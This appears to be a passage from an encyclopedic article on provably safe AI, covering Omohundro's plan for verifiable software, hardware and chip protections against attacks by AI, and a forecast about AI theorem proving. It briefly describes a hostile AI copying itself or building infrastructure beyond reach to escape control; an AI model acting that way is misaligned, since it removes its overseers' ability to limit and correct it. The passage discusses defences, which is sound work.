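Critics also questioned whether the specification could cover harm to other systems. Programmers can prove properties of a program itself, such as that it has no buffer overflows (a common type of security hole) or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. But a program might exchange ordinary messages with a database server elsewhere on the internet, and a certain sequence of them could trigger an undiscovered bug in the server. To prove that the program never causes this, programmers would have to include in the world model the code of the server and of every other system the program might contact. They could not do this for people or living cells, which have no code to include.

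Omohundro's answer to the general problem was to design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. This is a good answer to the theorem that no algorithm can verify every program, because engineers can use only programs that come with proofs. It doesn't solve the database example, where the difficulty comes from a system that someone else designed.

When asked whether one could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro described a narrower aim. He wants to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, using software without security holes, hardware that doesn't leak secret keys and cryptography that withstands mathematical attacks. Proven protection for the chips that AI runs on could also limit how much computing power an AI can use and whether it can copy itself.

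This version is much more plausible, because each part has a specification people can write down. But it also offers less protection, since, as another participant pointed out, a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere out of reach. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. His long-term plan would require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he considered the period before that the most dangerous.

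### The forecast about theorem proving

Dickson's critics and supporters also disagreed about how soon such proofs would become practical. Omohundro acknowledged that the limited use of formal methods so far was some evidence of serious obstacles. But he reported in 2024 that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs by 2026, and he believed safety applications would quickly follow.

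The first part of this forecast has largely come true. AI systems now produce proofs of new results in research mathematics, and the Lean proof assistant has checked many of them. The second part has not come true for trained neural networks. Ladner and colleagues report that the best verifiers of 2026 used the same basic approach as those of 2025, linear bounds with branch and bound. All the networks in the competition are far smaller than a modern language model.

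AI has helped build a verifier, Vibecheck, but the verifier uses known techniques. Better theorem provers help most when a short proof exists but nobody has found it, and there may be no short proof that a network is robust. Theorem provers also need an exact statement to prove. Mathematical conjectures can be stated exactly, but nobody has yet done this for what it means for a language model to be harmless.

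The forecast is more promising for ordinary software. Programmers write code according to a plan, and they can add the intermediate claims that a proof needs as they go. If AI makes this easy, a hospital could run software with a proof that no message from outside can make it reveal patient records, even if the attacker is an AI. The proof would still depend on the hospital's hardware working correctly and on a correct definition of "reveal", but it wouldn't require anyone to understand or verify the attacker's network.
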